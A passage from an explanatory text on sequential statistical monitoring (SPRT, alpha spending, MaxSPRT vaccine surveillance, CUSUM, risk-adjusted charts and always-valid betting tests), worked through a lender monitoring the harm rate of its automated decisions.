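All three numbers are approximations. The SPRT formulas ignore overshoot, so the true average at the 2% rate is somewhat higher than 1,070. The fixed-sample formula approximates the binomial distribution with a normal curve, and an exact calculation gives a slightly larger sample. Still, the SPRT needs only about half as many reviews as the fixed-sample test. At 500 reviews a day, a system that starts at the 2% rate would make an average of about 2,100 extra harmful decisions before the SPRT raised an alarm, and about 4,300 before the fixed-sample test ended.

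Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that among all tests whose error rates are no higher, the SPRT needs the fewest observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of lecture notes from MIT, describes this result as unexpectedly strong. No such test can use fewer observations on average under one hypothesis, even by using more under the other.

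The proof assumes that decisions are independent and that the harm rate is constant and equal to one of the two hypothesised values. It concerns only the average number of reviews, so a single run can last longer than the fixed-sample test. If the true rate is about 1.4%, the evidence favours neither hypothesis for long, and a similar approximation gives an average of about 1,900 reviews for the SPRT.

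### Dividing an error budget among planned looks

Some organisations can't test after every observation. In a clinical trial, results arrive slowly and the organisers may meet only two or three times a year. Pocock reports a survey of 40 cancer trials in which 33 investigators analysed results while the trial was running, most often every four or six months. Of the 38 investigators who answered a question about stopping early, 22 had no rule for it.

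A group sequential design sets the number of looks in advance and divides a fixed error budget among them. Pocock used the same stricter significance level at every look. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, the level is 2.94% for two looks, 1.58% for five and 1.06% for ten. The statisticians O'Brien and Fleming proposed a different division in 1979, which demands very strong evidence at first and relaxes later. As *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* explains, Pocock's limit for the standardised difference is a constant, whereas the O'Brien–Fleming limit falls in proportion to the square root of the information collected. With five equally spaced looks, the levels are as follows:

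| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 1.58% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1.58% | 0.84% |
| 4 | 1.58% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1.58% | 4.1% |

The choice of rule can determine whether a result counts as significant. Pocock applied his rule to a trial of two drug combinations for advanced non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, with five looks. By the last look, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other. If the treatments were equally good, the probability of a difference at least that large would be about 3.9%. That is below the 5% level for a single test and just below the O'Brien–Fleming limit of 4.1%, but above Pocock's limit of 1.58%. Investigators therefore have to choose the rule before they see the data.

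The O'Brien–Fleming rule suits a trial, where stopping early on limited evidence can leave doctors unsure which treatment is better. For a monitor of harm, Pocock's rule seems better. If the lender's system has been at 2% since launch, each day until the alarm adds another 1,000 harmful decisions, so the lender should allot more of its error budget to the early looks.

Both rules require a fixed number of equally spaced looks. In 1983, Lan and DeMets removed that restriction with alpha spending. The organisation chooses in advance a function that sets how much of the error budget it may have used at each fraction of the data collected. Suppose the lender allows a 1% chance of a false alarm over 50,000 reviews, or 100 days, and spends it evenly. A look after 10,000 reviews uses a fifth of the data, so the lender may spend 0.2%. If a regulator then asks for an unplanned look after 15,000 reviews,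 another 0.1% is available. The lender sets the limit for that look so that, if the harm rate is 1%, the chance of first crossing a limit at that look is 0.1%.

The lender can add looks in this way as long as it doesn't do so because the latest results seem worrying. The calculation assumes that the timing of looks doesn't depend on the results. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* identifies another assumption, that data used in an earlier test don't change afterwards. This assumption would fail whenever a reviewer revised a verdict already used in a test, for example after an appeal.

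### The maximized SPRT in vaccine surveillance

A practical weakness of the SPRT is that its result can depend on which alternative hypothesis is chosen. The Vaccine Safety Datalink discovered this when it adopted the test. The Datalink is a collaboration between the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and several health plans, whose records link each patient's vaccinations to later diagnoses. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, recalls that the team tested one new childhood vaccine against two alternative hypotheses, a 20% increase in risk and a doubling of risk, and got opposite answers.

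This can happen whenever the true risk lies between the hypotheses. If a vaccine raises a risk by 20%, the data fit no increase better than a doubling, even though a 20% increase fits better still. Likewise, if the lender's harm rate rises to 1.2%, an SPRT of 1% against 2% will usually accept the 1% rate, and the system will go on making 200 extra harmful decisions a day.

Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician on the project, replaced the single alternative with whichever increase best fits the data at each look. For rare events, his maximized SPRT (MaxSPRT) calculates

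log likelihood ratio = c × ln(c/μ) − (c − μ)

where c is the number of adverse events so far and μ is the number expected at the normal rate. If c is no higher than μ, the result is set to zero. Fitting the alternative to the data makes the ratio larger than it would be for an alternative fixed in advance, so Wald's limits no longer apply. Instead, investigators choose α and a maximum length of surveillance, and compute a limit that holds the chance of a false alarm at α over the whole period. (The mixture SPRT, which belongs to always-valid inference, averages over possible increases and needs no end date.)

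*Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events* (Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues, 2007) describes its use for a new meningococcal vaccine. Eight health plans updated their files every week, and the monitor counted selected diagnoses in the 42 days after each vaccination. It compared these counts with historical rates and, separately, with matched patients who had made a preventive visit without getting the vaccine. After 106 weeks and 119,972 doses, no outcome had crossed its limit. For example, 2 vaccinated patients had developed a low platelet count, compared with 0.73 expected. The formula gives about 0.74 for these counts, well below the limit of 2.86.

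When the first of those two cases appeared, in week 12, so few people had received the vaccine that a second case that week would have pushed the ratio to 4.45 and raised an alarm. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) therefore studies a version of the test that can't raise an alarm until a minimum number of events has occurred.

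Lieu and colleagues also tested MaxSPRT on past records of a rotavirus vaccine that left the US market in 1999 because it could cause a bowel obstruction in infants. MaxSPRT would have raised an alarm in May 1999, after 16 weeks of data. This would have given little extra warning, because doctors were sending the authorities more reports of the problem at about the same time.

### One real signal and nine spurious ones

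The Datalink's best-known success concerns a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox (MMRV), which US regulators licensed in 2005. Weekly monitoring showed a rise in seizures that peaked 7 to 10 days after vaccination. Fever caused almost all of them. Children who received the combined vaccine had 1.98 times the seizure risk of those who received the chickenpox vaccine as a separate injection (95% confidence interval 1.43 to 2.73). Davis reports that confirmatory analyses supported the finding. *Issues in pediatric vaccine-preventable diseases in low- to middle-income countries* gives a later figure of 4.3 excess seizures per 10,000 doses, or one for about every 2,300 children.

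The test could establish that the combined vaccine carried a higher seizure risk, but it could not settle whether the benefits justified that risk. According to *Varicella vaccination in Europe*, the CDC's advisory committee dropped its preference for the combined vaccine in 2008. The CDC came to recommend separate injections for the first dose in children aged 12 to 47 months, unless parents preferred the combined one. An expert panel cited in *Issues in pediatric vaccine-preventable diseases* accepted the seizure risk but still favoured the combined vaccine for the first dose, because it judged the benefits to be much greater.

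*Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) reviewed three years of monitoring in which the Datalink followed five vaccines, with five to seven outcomes for each, in a population of 9.2 million. Of the ten signals that appeared, investigators found nine to be spurious, and the other led to a change in national policy.

Chance alone can't easily explain nine false signals. If each of the 25 to 35 tests had a 5% chance of a false alarm, as in the meningococcal study, one or two false signals would be typical. Yih and colleagues also found imprecise background rates, changes over time in how doctors coded diagnoses, unsuitable comparison groups and errors in the records. A sequential test's error rate doesn't account for any of these problems. If the lender's normal harm rate is really 1.3% but it set the test's baseline at 1%, the test may correctly detect a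 difference that has always been there.

An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate. The Datalink team rechecked its signals by reading patients' charts, looking for clusters in time, and adjusting for confounding factors. But only a third of the 18 vaccine surveillance studies reviewed in *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* rigorously followed up their signals.

### Continuous or grouped looks

The vaccine teams could have saved effort by testing once a quarter with a group sequential limit, but a simple example from Coad shows what can be lost by waiting. Suppose reviewers check 2,130 of the lender's decisions in a fixed-sample test and raise an alarm if at least 32 are harmful. Once they have found the 32nd, the verdict can't change, because the count never falls. They can raise the alarm immediately with the same error rates. If the harm rate is 2%, they can do so after about 1,600 reviews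 on average instead of 2,130.

The same method works between the looks of a group sequential design. Silva and Kulldorff proved in 2015 that for every such design there is a continuous design that performs at least as well, and they concluded that surveillance teams should test whenever new data arrive. Pocock's figures are consistent with this result. Repeated looks raise the false-alarm rate if the limit was set for a single look, but the continuous design's limit allows for all of them.

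In practice, the frequency of testing depends on how often data arrive. Ten of the 18 studies in *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* tested weekly and five monthly. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* chose MaxSPRT partly because continuous methods perform well on data grouped over short intervals, and it tested monthly. Testing at intervals remains sensible where each test requires a committee or someone must first clean the records by hand.

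### When a sound system changes later

All these tests are designed to detect a rate that has been wrong from the start. They suit a new vaccine, whose effects on the body should be much the same in the first month as in the tenth. They also suit the first weeks of a new lending system. But they are poor at detecting a change in a system that has been sound for months.

If the lender starts an SPRT at launch and the harm rate is 1%, the test will probably accept that rate after about two days and stop, so it won't be running when a faulty update arrives in month four. The lender could remove the lower limit so that the test stops only when it raises an alarm, but evidence for the 1% rate would keep accumulating. After 100 good days and 50,000 reviews, the log-likelihood ratio would be about −156. If the rate then jumped to 2%, the log-likelihood ratio would rise by only 0.00391 per review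 and would need about 41,000 reviews to reach the alarm limit. During those 82 days, the system would make 82,000 extra harmful decisions, almost as many as in the worst case under quarterly audits.

Group sequential tests and MaxSPRT have a milder form of the problem. Like the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, they count from the start, so they react slowly to a later rise. They also end on a planned date or when the error budget runs out.

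The lender could instead start a new SPRT each time the old one accepts the 1% rate. Restarting discards the evidence from the good months, but each new test adds another 1% chance of a false alarm. With about 930 reviews per test, the lender would get a false alarm roughly every 93,000 reviews, or about once in six months. Because a false alarm will eventually occur, the error rate α no longer describes the monitor well. The average run length is a better measure, and it is the one used for the CUSUM procedure, which restarts its sum whenever it falls below zero.

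## CUSUM and related methods for detecting a change

E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, proposed the CUSUM in 1954 for inspecting factory output, where a machine may run well for months before it starts to turn out bad parts. The procedure keeps a score S, which starts at zero. After observation t, the new score is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ)

where ℓₜ is the log-likelihood ratio of that observation. The monitor raises an alarm as soon as Sₜ ≥ h, a limit chosen in advance.

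For the lender, the steps are the same as in the SPRT of 1% against 2%. A harmful decision adds 0.693 and an acceptable one subtracts 0.0102, unless the score is already at zero. A short run of decisions might look like this:

| Decisions | Outcome | Change in score | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | acceptable | none, already at zero | 0 |
| 3 | harmful | +0.693 | 0.693 |
| 4–40 | acceptable | −0.376 | 0.318 |
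| 41 | harmful | +0.693 | 1.011 |
| 42–160 | acceptable | −1.011 | 0 |
| 161 | harmful | +0.693 | 0.693 |

It takes 69 acceptable decisions to cancel the effect of one harmful decision on the score. The score therefore keeps falling back to zero at the normal rate of 1% and climbs at 2%. Xie and colleagues explain that, for any pair of distributions, the log-likelihood ratio has a negative average before the change and a positive average after it. The average after the change is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, and measures how much evidence one observation provides. For the lender, D is 0.00391.

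### A test that restarts at zero

The textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* describes the CUSUM as a series of restarted SPRTs with a different lower limit. The lender's SPRT accepted the 1% rate when its sum fell to −2.986. If a shift began while the sum stood at −2.9, the sum would take about 740 decisions at the 2% rate to return to zero. Page raised the lower limit to zero, which prevents this delay. He chose zero by intuition, and later proofs confirmed that it is the best choice.

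Restarting the CUSUM at zero discards only evidence that the system used to be sound, which has no bearing on whether it has since changed. Without a floor, that evidence accumulates and delays detection, as it did for the SPRT that took 82 days to detect a shift. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, call this "building up credit".

The score Sₜ can also be found by adding up the evidence from each past decision to the present, as if the shift had begun at that decision, and taking the largest total, or zero if all the totals are negative. When an alarm sounds, the estimated start of the shift is therefore just after the score last stood at zero. If that was at 2:10 on Tuesday afternoon, the lender's engineers can start by checking whatever they installed that day.

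### Setting the limit

A short argument links the limit h to a guaranteed minimum for the ARL. Divide the run into cycles, each of which starts with the score at zero and ends when the score returns to zero or reaches h. If nothing has changed, Wald's argument applies to each cycle, and the chance that it reaches h is at most e^−h. A false alarm therefore takes at least e^h cycles on average, and each cycle contains at least one decision, so

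ARL ≥ e^h

*Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) gives the same bound for dependent observations, provided the likelihood ratios account for the dependence.

Suppose the lender accepts one false alarm a year, which is one per 36.5 million decisions. Then

h = ln(36,500,000) ≈ 17.4

detection delay ≈ 17.4 / 0.00391 ≈ 4,450 decisions

At 100,000 decisions a day, spread evenly around the clock, 4,450 decisions take 64 minutes. The shift adds one harmful decision per hundred, so it causes about 44 excess harms before the alarm, compared with an average of 45,000 under perfect quarterly audits.

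This calculation assumes that the lender knows immediately whether each decision was harmful. If it learned this a year later, the alarm would come a year and 64 minutes after the shift.

The bound on the ARL is very conservative because it assumes that every cycle has the full e^−h chance of reaching the limit. For the lender, 99 cycles in 100 end with their first decision, because that decision is acceptable and the score stays at zero. Allowing for this, the chance per cycle is about 0.008 × e^−h and the average cycle lasts 3.2 decisions, so the ARL is about 400 × e^h. A limit of 11.4 would be enough for one false alarm a year, and the same division gives a delay of about 2,900 decisions, or 42 minutes.

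Organisations that want an accurate average run length (ARL) can calculate it using the method in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000). The method divides the range from zero to h into about 250 small steps, calculates the probability of moving from each step to every other, and solves the resulting equations for the average time to reach h. In the paper's application, a limit of 4.5 gives an ARL of about 9,600 patients, whereas e^4.5 is only 90.

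Because the ARL is an average, a monitor can have a long ARL and still be likely to raise a false alarm early. For example, a monitor with a 50% chance of a false alarm on its first day, and otherwise none for two years, would have an ARL of about a year. This can't happen with a CUSUM. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, shows that for e-detectors, which include CUSUM-style monitors, the chance of a false alarm within the first t observations is at most t divided by the guaranteed ARL. With a limit of 17.4, the lender's chance of a false alarm in the first month is at most one in twelve.

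### The price of fewer false alarms

Combining the two formulas gives the central relation of the subject:

detection delay ≈ ln(ARL) / D

The delay grows with the logarithm of the ARL, so making false alarms much rarer adds little to it. To go from one false alarm a year to one a decade, the lender has to raise the limit by ln 10, or 2.3. That adds about 590 decisions to the delay, which takes eight and a half minutes and includes six more harmful decisions. Xie and colleagues cite a proof that any reduction in delay another procedure could achieve at the same ARL becomes negligible relative to the delay as the ARL grows.

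The detection delay is roughly inversely proportional to D, and for small shifts D is roughly proportional to the square of the rise in the harm rate. A shift half as large therefore takes about four times as long to detect and causes about twice as many excess harms before the alarm.

### Lorden's criterion and Moustakides' proof

The delay also depends on when the shift occurs. If the lender's score is already at 5 after a run of bad luck, a shift at that moment tends to be detected sooner. *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (Lorden, 1971) uses a worst-case criterion to compare procedures fairly. Each procedure is judged by its largest expected delay over every possible moment of change and every possible history of observations before it. The best procedure is the one with the smallest worst case among those with the required ARL.

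Veeravalli and Banerjee point out that the worst case for the CUSUM occurs when the score is at zero at the moment of change, since any other score is closer to the limit. The 64-minute figure is based on a start from zero, so it is a worst-case average. An individual detection can still take longer by chance.

Lorden proved that the CUSUM is asymptotically optimal, meaning that the ratio of its worst-case delay to the best possible delay approaches 1 as the ARL grows. The proof relies on the optimality of the SPRT. In *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, Moustakides (1986) showed that the CUSUM is exactly optimal. No procedure with at least the same ARL has a shorter worst-case delay.

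Both results assume that the observations are independent and that their distributions before and after the change are known exactly. They also assume that the change is sudden and lasting. In the lender's case, the harm rate would have to be exactly 1% until some decision and exactly 2% from then on.

Lorden's criterion may also be too pessimistic. In 1985 Pollak proposed a milder one, which still assumes the worst time for the change but averages over the histories before it. In an interpretation by Moustakides that Veeravalli and Banerjee report, Lorden's criterion fits an adversary who can see the data and picks the worst moment for the change, while Pollak's fits one who knows only how well the monitor performs. A fraud ring with a source inside the lender might resemble the first adversary. The timing of a faulty software update doesn't depend on the score, so Pollak's criterion seems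 closer to the usual case. For long ARLs the CUSUM is asymptotically optimal under both criteria.

### Shewhart, EWMA, Shiryaev–Roberts and Page–Hinkley

The alternatives to the CUSUM differ mainly in how they treat past observations. In the table, ℓₜ is again the log-likelihood ratio of observation t, Lₜ is the likelihood ratio, and xₜ is the raw observation, such as 1 for a harmful decision and 0 for any other. Each monitor raises an alarm when its statistic reaches a limit.

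| Method | Statistic | Changes it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Shewhart chart | ℓₜ for the latest observation or batch | large and sudden |
| CUSUM | Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ) | lasting, and close to the size it was designed for |
| EWMA | Zₜ = λℓₜ + (1 − λ)Zₜ₋₁ | small if λ is small, large if λ is near 1 |
| Shiryaev–Roberts | Rₜ = (1 + Rₜ₋₁) × Lₜ | much the same as the CUSUM |
| Page–Hinkley | mₜ − (lowest m so far), where mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + xₜ − (average of x so far) − δ | lasting rises of more than δ |

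The Shewhart chart, which dates from the 1920s, is the simplest method because it uses only the current observation. Xie and colleagues note that, for a given rate of false alarms, it has the highest chance of catching a change on the observation at which it occurs. That would have suited Knight, where comparing outgoing and incoming orders would have shown a gross mismatch almost immediately. The chart is a poor choice for detecting a modest rise in the harm rate, which may not show clearly in any single day's data.

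The lender's earlier rule of raising an alarm when reviewers found 10, 12 or 15 harmful decisions in a day's 500 files was a Shewhart chart. A CUSUM can use the same 500 reviews, with its limit set to give the same rate of false alarms. The approximate delays for a shift from 1% to 2% are as follows:

| Average time to a false alarm | Delay with daily counts | Delay with a CUSUM | Extra harmful decisions avoided |
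|---|---|---|---|
| 32 days | 1.8 days | 1.5 days | 300 |
| about 6 months | 3.3 days | 2.4 days | 900 |
| about 13 years | 12 days | 4.1 days | 7,900 |

The CUSUM delays are somewhat shorter than h / 0.00391 because each restart at zero erases some of the statistic's decline. The CUSUM hardly shortens the delay if the lender can accept a false alarm every month, but it cuts the delay by two thirds if false alarms must be very rare. If the harm rate jumped to 10%, the first day's reviews would contain about 50 harmful decisions, and either method would raise the alarm that day.

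The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) gives observations less weight as they age. With λ = 1 it uses only the latest observation and becomes a Shewhart chart. With λ = 0.001, the weight of a decision halves after about 690 more decisions, or ten minutes at the lender's volume. The original version averages the raw observations instead of the log-likelihood ratios, so it can be computed without assuming a distribution before or after the change. Setting its limit still requires knowing how the data normally vary.

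Like the CUSUM, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure uses the likelihood ratio for every possible starting point of the shift, but it adds the ratios instead of taking the largest. It raises an alarm when the sum, R, reaches a limit B, which guarantees an ARL of at least B. As long as nothing has changed, R grows by 1 per observation on average, so its average value at a false alarm equals the ARL. R is at least B at every alarm, so the ARL is also at least B.

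Veeravalli and Banerjee report that this procedure is exactly optimal for a change in the distant future, and that a variant with a carefully chosen starting value comes extremely close to the best possible delay under Pollak's criterion. The leading term in the delay is ln(ARL) / D, as for the CUSUM, so the lender would gain little by switching.

The Page–Hinkley test is a close relative of the CUSUM. For yes-or-no outcomes, the CUSUM's step can be rewritten as

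ℓₜ = 0.703 × (xₜ − 0.0144)

so the lender's CUSUM amounts to a Page–Hinkley test with a fixed baseline of 1% and δ equal to 0.44 percentage points. The usual Page–Hinkley test takes its baseline from the stream itself. That is convenient when nobody knows the normal rate, but a slow deterioration raises the baseline along with the harm rate and may never trigger an alarm.

### Designing for the wrong size of change

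Like the SPRT, the lender's CUSUM detects small shifts poorly. Its score falls on average when the true harm rate is below 1.44% (the 0.0144 in that formula), so if the rate rises to 1.2%, an alarm comes only when a chance run of harms carries the score to the limit.

*Change Detection Algorithms* stresses that a CUSUM is optimal for only one size of change. When the size is unknown, it suggests choosing the smallest change that matters, the most likely one, or the one that would do the most harm if missed. The choice makes a large difference to the lender. In the table below, each limit is set so that false alarms actually occur about once a year, and the lender again learns every outcome immediately.

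| CUSUM designed for a rate of | If the rate rises to 1.2% | If the rate rises to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 9.8 hours, 82 excess harms | 75 minutes, 52 excess harms |
| 2% | 4.6 days, 920 excess harms | 39 minutes, 27 excess harms |

Designing for too small a shift adds 25 excess harms if the shift is large, while designing for too large a shift adds more than 800 if it is small. With the cautious limit of 17.4, the bottom left entry would be much worse, at more than 100 days and about 20,000 excess harms. This favours designing for the smallest change that matters. The lender shouldn't go below that, though, because a CUSUM designed for 1.2% starts to climb once the rate passes about 1.1% and will eventually raise an alarm about a rise the lender may be willing to tolerate.

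Designing a CUSUM for the wrong size of change matters less when there is little data. Steiner and Woodall simulated surgeons whose patients' death rate rose from 10% to 12.5% after the hundredth patient. A CUSUM designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death was above its limit at patient 200 in 12% of the simulations. One designed for the true increase would have been above its limit in 15%, so it too would have missed most of these increases within 100 patients.

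The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) removes the need to choose. At each step it searches over both the starting point of the shift and its size, and uses the combination that fits best. Suppose c of the n decisions since some possible starting point were harmful. If c/n is above 1%, the evidence for a shift at that point is

c × ln[(c/n) / 0.01] + (n − c) × ln[(1 − c/n) / 0.99]

and the score is the largest such value over all starting points. MaxSPRT fits the size of the increase in the same way, but only for data counted from the start of surveillance. Lorden proved that a GLR procedure is asymptotically optimal for every size of change at once, for a broad class of distributions that includes yes-or-no outcomes. To first order, not knowing the size of the shift costs nothing.

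The GLR takes more computing time than a CUSUM because it has to reconsider every possible starting point after every decision, whereas a CUSUM needs only the previous score and the latest outcome. By the end of its first day, the lender would be searching 100,000 starting points. The usual remedy is to search only a recent window. Xie and colleagues note that this can preserve asymptotic optimality if the window is long enough for the chosen rate of false alarms. A window of 10,000 decisions would be too short for a rise to 1.2%, which takes even the best-designed CUSUM about 41,000 decisions to detect.

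An option that takes less computation is to run several CUSUMs side by side, for example for rates of 1.2%, 1.5%, 2% and 5%, and raise an alarm when any of them reaches the limit. Only the previous score of each CUSUM has to be stored. Running four creates more opportunities for a false alarm, but raising the common limit by ln 4, or about 1.4, is enough to keep the guaranteed ARL. The higher limit adds five minutes to the delay if the rate rises to 2%.

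### Adjusting for predicted risk

The harm rate can also rise because the cases have become harder. Suppose 80% of the lender's applications are easy, with 0.5% of decisions normally harmful, and the other 20% are hard, with 3% normally harmful. The overall rate is 1%. If an advertisement doubles the share of hard applications to 40%, the overall rate rises to 1.5%, and an ordinary CUSUM will eventually raise an alarm even though the system handles each kind of application as well as before.

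Steiner and colleagues solved this problem for heart surgeons, who differ greatly in the patients they take on. Their risk-adjusted CUSUM compares each outcome with the risk predicted for that patient before the operation. If p is the predicted risk of death and the monitor looks for an increase in the odds of death by a factor R, the steps are

patient dies: ln[R / (1 − p + Rp)]

patient survives: ln[1 / (1 − p + Rp)]

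With R = 2, the death of a patient with a predicted risk of 2.5% adds 0.67, and survival subtracts 0.024. For a patient with a predicted risk of about 54%, death adds 0.26 and survival subtracts 0.43. Odds are more convenient than probabilities because doubling a probability of 54% would take it above 100%.

The data covered 6,994 operations at one British centre from 1992 to 1998, and 461 of the patients died within 30 days of surgery. Steiner and colleagues used the first two years of data to fit a model that predicts the risk of death from a standard score based on factors such as age and kidney function. The predicted risks ranged from 2.5% to 86%. They then ran the monitor on the remaining five years of data as if in real time, with one CUSUM to detect a doubling of the odds of death and another to detect a halving.

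The trainee surgeons had a death rate of 2.5%, and an unadjusted CUSUM signalled in March 1995 that their results were unusually good. It signalled unusually bad results for one experienced surgeon before the end of 1994. Both signals disappeared after risk adjustment. The trainees had easy cases, and if an operation went badly wrong, a senior surgeon took over and was credited with the outcome. The experienced surgeon had operated on sicker patients. Without the adjustment, the hospital might have copied the trainees' methods and investigated a surgeon who was performing as expected.

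The likelihood-based steps also speed up detection. Many hospitals instead chart a running total of expected deaths minus observed deaths. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* (Cordier, Prieur and colleagues, 2024) describes this chart as easy for surgeons to read without statistical training. Steiner and colleagues put these simpler steps into a CUSUM and set both versions to an ARL of 9,600 patients. When the odds of death doubled, the likelihood-based version took 215 patients on average to raise an alarm and the simpler one took 485. Steiner and Woodall recommend showing surgeons the familiar expected-minus-observed chart while a risk-adjusted CUSUM runs in the background and generates the alarms. They add that the optimality proof covers only patients with equal risk, though the procedure is probably close to optimal for others.

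A risk-adjusted score measures whether decisions cause more harm than predicted, so it can miss a rise in total harm. In the lender's example, the adjusted score would stay low after the advertisement because both kinds of application still produce no more harm than predicted. But the system would be making 500 more harmful decisions a day, which may well be more than the lender tolerates. A lender that cares about both the total harm and the quality of its decisions needs both the adjusted and unadjusted scores.

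The adjustment also depends on who supplies the predictions. The surgical risk score left out some relevant factors, such as lung disease, partly because surgeons judge them subjectively. If they had been included, a surgeon who overstated them, knowingly or not, would always appear to do better than predicted. The lender would create the same problem if it took p from the credit model it was monitoring. If a fault made the model overestimate every applicant's risk of default, the model would refuse good applicants, and a reviewer's finding of harm would count for less wherever the inflated prediction had made harm look likely. The predictions should therefore come from a separate model, fitted to data from before the monitoring began.

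## Always-valid inference

The SPRT and the CUSUM both require an exact harm rate for a sound system and another for a faulty one. The lender may instead tolerate any rate up to 1%, have no idea how bad a fault would be, and want to check the results whenever somebody asks. Always-valid inference, also called anytime-valid inference, suits this situation because its tests and intervals keep their error guarantees however often the lender checks the results. Most of its methods are easiest to understand as a gambler's bets against the system.

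### Betting that harm exceeds the tolerated rate

The gambler starts with one unit of money. Before each reviewed decision he chooses a stake, λ. The reviewer then reports X, which is 1 if the decision was harmful and 0 if it wasn't. In the version used by Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, each round multiplies his wealth by the betting factor

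Lₜ = 1 + λₜ(Xₜ − p₀)

where p₀ is the tolerated harm rate, here 1%. The gambler can base λₜ on everything he has seen so far, but he has to choose it before he sees Xₜ. The stake can't be negative or exceed 1/p₀ = 100, so he never ends up in debt. An unusually bad run of seven decisions might go like this:

| Decision | Stake λ | Outcome | Betting factor | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
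| 1 | 5 | acceptable | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 5 | acceptable | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 5 | harmful | 5.95 | 5.37 |
| 4 | 10 | acceptable | 0.90 | 4.83 |
| 5 | 10 | harmful | 10.90 | 52.7 |
| 6 | 10 | acceptable | 0.90 | 47.4 |
| 7 | 10 | harmful | 10.90 | 517 |

If the system is within tolerance, no way of choosing the stakes can make the gambler's expected wealth grow. Let pₜ be the chance that decision t is harmful, given everything that came before it. The expected betting factor is then

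1 + λₜ(pₜ − p₀)

which is at most 1 whenever pₜ ≤ p₀. His expected wealth therefore never rises above the one unit he started with. Stopping early doesn't help him either, because stopping is the same as staking zero from then on. Statisticians call a wealth process with this property an e-process.

An inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939 turns the wealth into an alarm. If the harm rate is within tolerance,

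P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To see why, suppose the gambler stops as soon as his wealth reaches 1/α. His expected wealth is at least 1/α times the chance that he gets there, and it can't exceed 1, so that chance is at most α. With α = 1%, the lender raises the alarm when the gambler's wealth reaches 100, which happens at the seventh decision in the table. If the system stays within tolerance, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the stream runs.

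The proof allows the harm rate to vary, as long as every decision's chance of harm, given the past, stays at or below 1%. Dependent data can break this condition. The proof also works when X takes any value from 0 to 1, so the lender could score a wrongly refused mortgage as 1 and a wrongly refused car loan as 0.2, with p₀ as the tolerated average score.

The stakes don't affect the guarantee, but they determine how quickly the test detects an excessive harm rate. With λ = 1.01, a harmful decision doubles the gambler's wealth and an acceptable one multiplies it by 0.99, the same factors as in the lender's SPRT of 1% against 2%. If the true rate is 2%, this stake makes his wealth grow faster in the long run than any other constant stake. His wealth typically reaches 100 after about 1,180 reviews, or 2.4 days at 500 reviews a day. Higher stakes can ruin him even when he is right. With λ = 10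 and a harm rate of 2%, he loses 10% of his wealth on 98 decisions out of 100, and his wealth typically halves every 12 or 13 reviews.

The lender can also report the evidence as a p-value. *Always Valid Inference* defines an always-valid p-value as one that can be interpreted the same way whenever the user chooses to stop. In the betting game, 1 divided by the gambler's highest wealth so far is such a p-value. After the fifth decision in the table, it is 1/52.7, or 1.9%. A manager who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm could then act, while a regulator who insists on 1% would wait.

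Timans and colleagues run a separate betting game for each possible setting of a system's decision threshold, such as the lowest credit score a lender accepts. They drop a setting when its gambler's wealth reaches the alarm limit, and if no settings remain, the model itself needs repair. The guarantee covers each setting separately, so it doesn't protect a lender that keeps switching to whichever remaining setting looks best.

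### Confidence sequences

Besides an alarm, the lender may want a range for the current harm rate. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate at any one sample size. If the lender recalculates it every day, some of the intervals will eventually miss. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals with a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true rate. As *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains, the difference lies in the position of "for every t":

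ordinary interval: for every t, P(interval t contains the rate) ≥ 95%

confidence sequence: P(for every t, interval t contains the rate) ≥ 95%

The betting game produces a confidence sequence if the lender runs one game against each possible harm rate and keeps the rates whose gamblers haven't reached the limit. The bound L in Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule comes from a one-sided confidence sequence, so it holds at all times simultaneously.

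Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a formula simple enough to calculate by hand. It applies to independent observations whose extremes are no more common than those of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1:

average ± 1.7 × √{[ln ln(2t) + 0.72 × ln(10.4/α)] / t}

With α = 5%, it compares with an ordinary interval as follows:

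| Observations | Ordinary 95% interval | 95% confidence sequence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±0.062 | ±0.130 | 2.1 |
| 100,000 | ±0.0062 | ±0.0135 | 2.2 |

The ratio barely changes because ln ln(2t) grows very slowly. Howard and colleagues recommend the formula only where simplicity matters. A version that has to be calculated by computer gives an interval at most twice as wide as the ordinary one across sample sizes spanning five orders of magnitude. Even so, doubling the width means the lender needs about four times as much data for the same precision.

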